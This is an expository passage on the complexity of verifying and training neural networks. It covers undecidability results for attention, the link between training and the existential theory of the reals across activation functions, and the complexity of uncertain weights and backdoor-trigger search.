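*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a proof that two layers of the usual softmax attention are enough for undecidability, so hard attention is not essential either. It notes that the case of one layer is open. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), verification is undecidable even without infinite precision, when every computation uses finitely many bits but there is no fixed limit on how many.

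### When the weights are the unknowns

In training, the weights are the variables. Two identity neurons in a row compute v · (u · x). If the weights are known, say u = 3 and v = 5, the output 15x is linear in the input. If instead the data require the output 2 for the input x = 1, the weights must satisfy

u · v = 2.

The solutions form a hyperbola, which linear inequalities cannot describe. The same weights must also fit every data point, so a large data set can impose a system of polynomial equations on them. Hankala and colleagues report that earlier work proved training is ∃R-complete for ReLU and for linear activation functions. Tarski's method can therefore decide whether suitable weights exist, but the problem is probably harder than verifying the trained network.

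Hankala and colleagues extend this to every activation function f. An instance of their training problem consists of a network without weights, a finite list of data points, a cost function built from arithmetic operations, and a threshold for the total error. The problem is to decide whether some real weights and biases meet the threshold. Neurons may apply f or the identity, and some edges can have their weight fixed at 1.

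Deciding whether some choice of weights meets the training conditions is provably equivalent to the existential theory of the reals with a symbol for the activation function f. The training conditions can be written as a formula in this theory. Conversely, a formula can be turned into a training problem in which the weights serve as the formula's variables. An edge with weight u turns the input 1 into u, a second edge with weight v turns u into uv, and a neuron turns u into f(u).

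| Activation function | Verification with known weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | in P | ∃R-complete |
| ReLU | NP-complete | ∃R-complete |
| Sigmoid | decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is yes | decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes |
| Sine | decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | undecidable |

Hankala and colleagues settle a question from the earlier work about how hard it is to train networks with sigmoid activations. Their result does not need the rare function NLReLU, as Isac and colleagues' theorem on verification does, because the weights already provide products.

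The sine row shows why a result about training does not carry over to the trained network. Richardson's argument needs the condition sin(p · x) = 0 with both p and x unknown. In the training problem, p and x can be the weights of two consecutive edges, so a sine neuron can receive their product. After training, every weight is a fixed number and the sine neurons receive only linear combinations of the inputs, so the proof of undecidability no longer has the unbounded products it needs.

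Bounding the weights and biases would also make training with sine decidable, if Schanuel's conjecture holds. The data points are fixed numbers, so if every weight and bias lies in a given interval, all quantities in the formula are bounded and the theorem on bounded inputs applies.

Hankala and colleagues suggest that their result explains why researchers have found sine networks hard to train. This explanation is weak because undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide, for all architectures and data sets, whether weights with a given error exist. In practice, researchers only look for weights that are good enough for one architecture and data set.

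### Uncertain weights

Hardware faults raise a question between verification and training. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in a stored weight, and analog chips reproduce weights only approximately. In a 2026 paper on security properties, Wurm asks whether some choice of weights within given ranges and some permitted input can together produce an unsafe output.

This problem is ∃R-complete even for networks in which every neuron applies the identity, and it remains so if each weight can vary only within a narrow interval. Wurm's proof starts from systems of equations of the forms a + b = c and a · b = 1, with every unknown in a short interval between 1/2 and 2.

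The difficulty depends on where the uncertainty enters the network, because uncertain weights multiply the values of neurons, while uncertain inputs are multiplied only by known weights. Searching for a backdoor in a ReLU network, for example, means determining whether some trigger works on all inputs in a given set. The trigger changes only the input, so the formula stays linear. If the trigger can take only finitely many values, Wurm places this problem exactly one level above NP, in the class of problems about whether some certificate passes a test for every possible challenge.

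*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* considers random noise in the weights. This differs from verification with unknown weights because the noise changes the weights before verification starts, so the verifier receives known numbers.
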